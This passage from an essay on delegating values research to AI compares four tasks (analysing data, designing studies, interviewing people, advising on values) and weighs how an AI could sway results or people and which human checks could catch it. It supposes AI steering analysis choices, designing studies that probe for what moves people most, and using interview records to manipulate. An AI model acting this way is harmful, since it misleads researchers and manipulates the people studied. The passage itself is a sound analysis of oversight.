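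Carlsmith also considers the worry that alignment research would require AI to study dangerous subjects, including human psychology. The training text of leading models already covers them, so excluding these subjects from the research would prevent only some extra exposure. Carlsmith thinks the research is worth that risk. This argument is convincing for general psychology, which any model can learn from novels, but less so for records of what particular people regret, because those records often don't exist until a researcher collects them.

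Even if the AI behaved as intended, delegation could make people more dependent on it and weaken their own understanding. Carlsmith worries about this a little but expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. The loss may be greater for research on values than for other research. If a town has an AI work out its views on parking, the residents avoid many dull meetings, but they also miss the arguments in which some of them would have formed a view.

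### Four tasks

These arguments apply very unevenly to the different jobs that make up value research. The table compares four of them.

| Task | What the AI newly learns | How it can influence people | Check that doesn't depend on its persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing existing data | Patterns in records that somebody already holds | A report to researchers | New data, and repeated analysis |
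| Designing studies | How people respond to the questions it chose | The wording and choice of questions | A second study by another team |
| Interviewing people | Private hopes, fears and regrets | Live conversation | Earlier written statements, and later interviews by people |
| Advising people on what to value | What changes a particular person's mind | Advice that is meant to change values | Hardly any |

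Many social scientists have begun to use AI to analyse existing data. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 of them and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, while 20% had adopted agents that write and run the analysis. An AI that does this work learns little that the data's owner couldn't have found out without it.

The agent's best chance to influence the result is in choosing the method. In Anthropic's experiment, professional analysts usually adopted whichever option their agent favoured in each of four choices. Four choices between two options allow 2⁴ = 16 analyses, and a computer can easily run them all. If 15 of the 16 give the same answer, the agent's preference hardly matters, but if only eight do, readers ought to know. People would still have to decide what counts as an error in Nora's choices, preferably before they see any results.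 With these precautions, there is little reason not to delegate the analysis.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from carrying out a set task, to working out how to reach a given goal, to deciding which problems deserve attention. An AI that designs studies does the second job and may do some of the third. Its choices determine what researchers find out. Offering Nora cake for next week would show them whether she is merely tempted, while varying the coupons would show them how to sell to her. Either study might be proposed as research on self-control.

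A check is still possible, but it now requires a second study, in which another team investigates the same question without seeing the AI's design. If 70% of people support a policy in one study and 50% in the other, differences in design may account for most of the gap. A sensible compromise is to let the AI propose many designs and have people choose among them. They should be wary of any study designed to find whatever moves people most, since that resembles the search for weak points that Dai describes.

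An AI that interviews people can respond to each answer, and so influence the evidence it is collecting. It also hears things that sales records don't contain. Nora, for example, might tell it that she started buying cake after her mother died.

Researchers could ask people to write down their views beforehand, as in the Habermas Machine study, and have human interviewers talk to a random sample again some months later. People change their answers anyway, so this needs a comparison group. Suppose that 40 of 200 people name a different main value in the second interview when an AI conducted the first, but only 20 of 200 do so when a person conducted both. The extra 10 percentage points would suggest that the AI had influenced some people's answers, though people might also tell a human interviewer different things. This check is slower and noisier than rerunning an analysis, but still useful.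 It doesn't prevent the interview records from helping any system that later obtains them to manipulate people. Delegating interviews therefore seems reasonable only with a fixed guide, a human comparison and strict limits on who can use the transcripts.

Advising people on what to value is meant to influence them, and there is almost no way to check whether the advice was good. Suppose one adviser would convince Nora that cake is a harmless pleasure, while another would teach her to find it disgusting. A year later, she might sincerely thank whichever adviser she had. Her gratitude wouldn't show which one was right, because her adviser helped form the standard by which she now judges. Her earlier statements can't settle the question either, since good advice also changes people's minds. She could listen to two advisers who disagree, which would expose some omissions, but the more persuasive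 one might still win.

An AI can do some parts of this job that people can check. It can tell Nora what a daily slice does to her health, report how others felt after giving it up, and point out that two things she said last week contradict each other. Supporters of moral advice from AI would call this too timid, and they have a point, because the bakery will keep advertising even if her assistant holds back. But if the AI also tells her which of her wishes should take priority, no one has a good way to find out whether it was right.

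The same chatbot might interview someone in the morning and advise them in the afternoon. It would then know everything they had said in the interview and keep whatever trust it had earned by listening. Developers could prevent this by using separate systems and not giving the adviser access to the interviews. The advice would fit each person less well, and the adviser would know about Nora's mother only if Nora chose to mention her.
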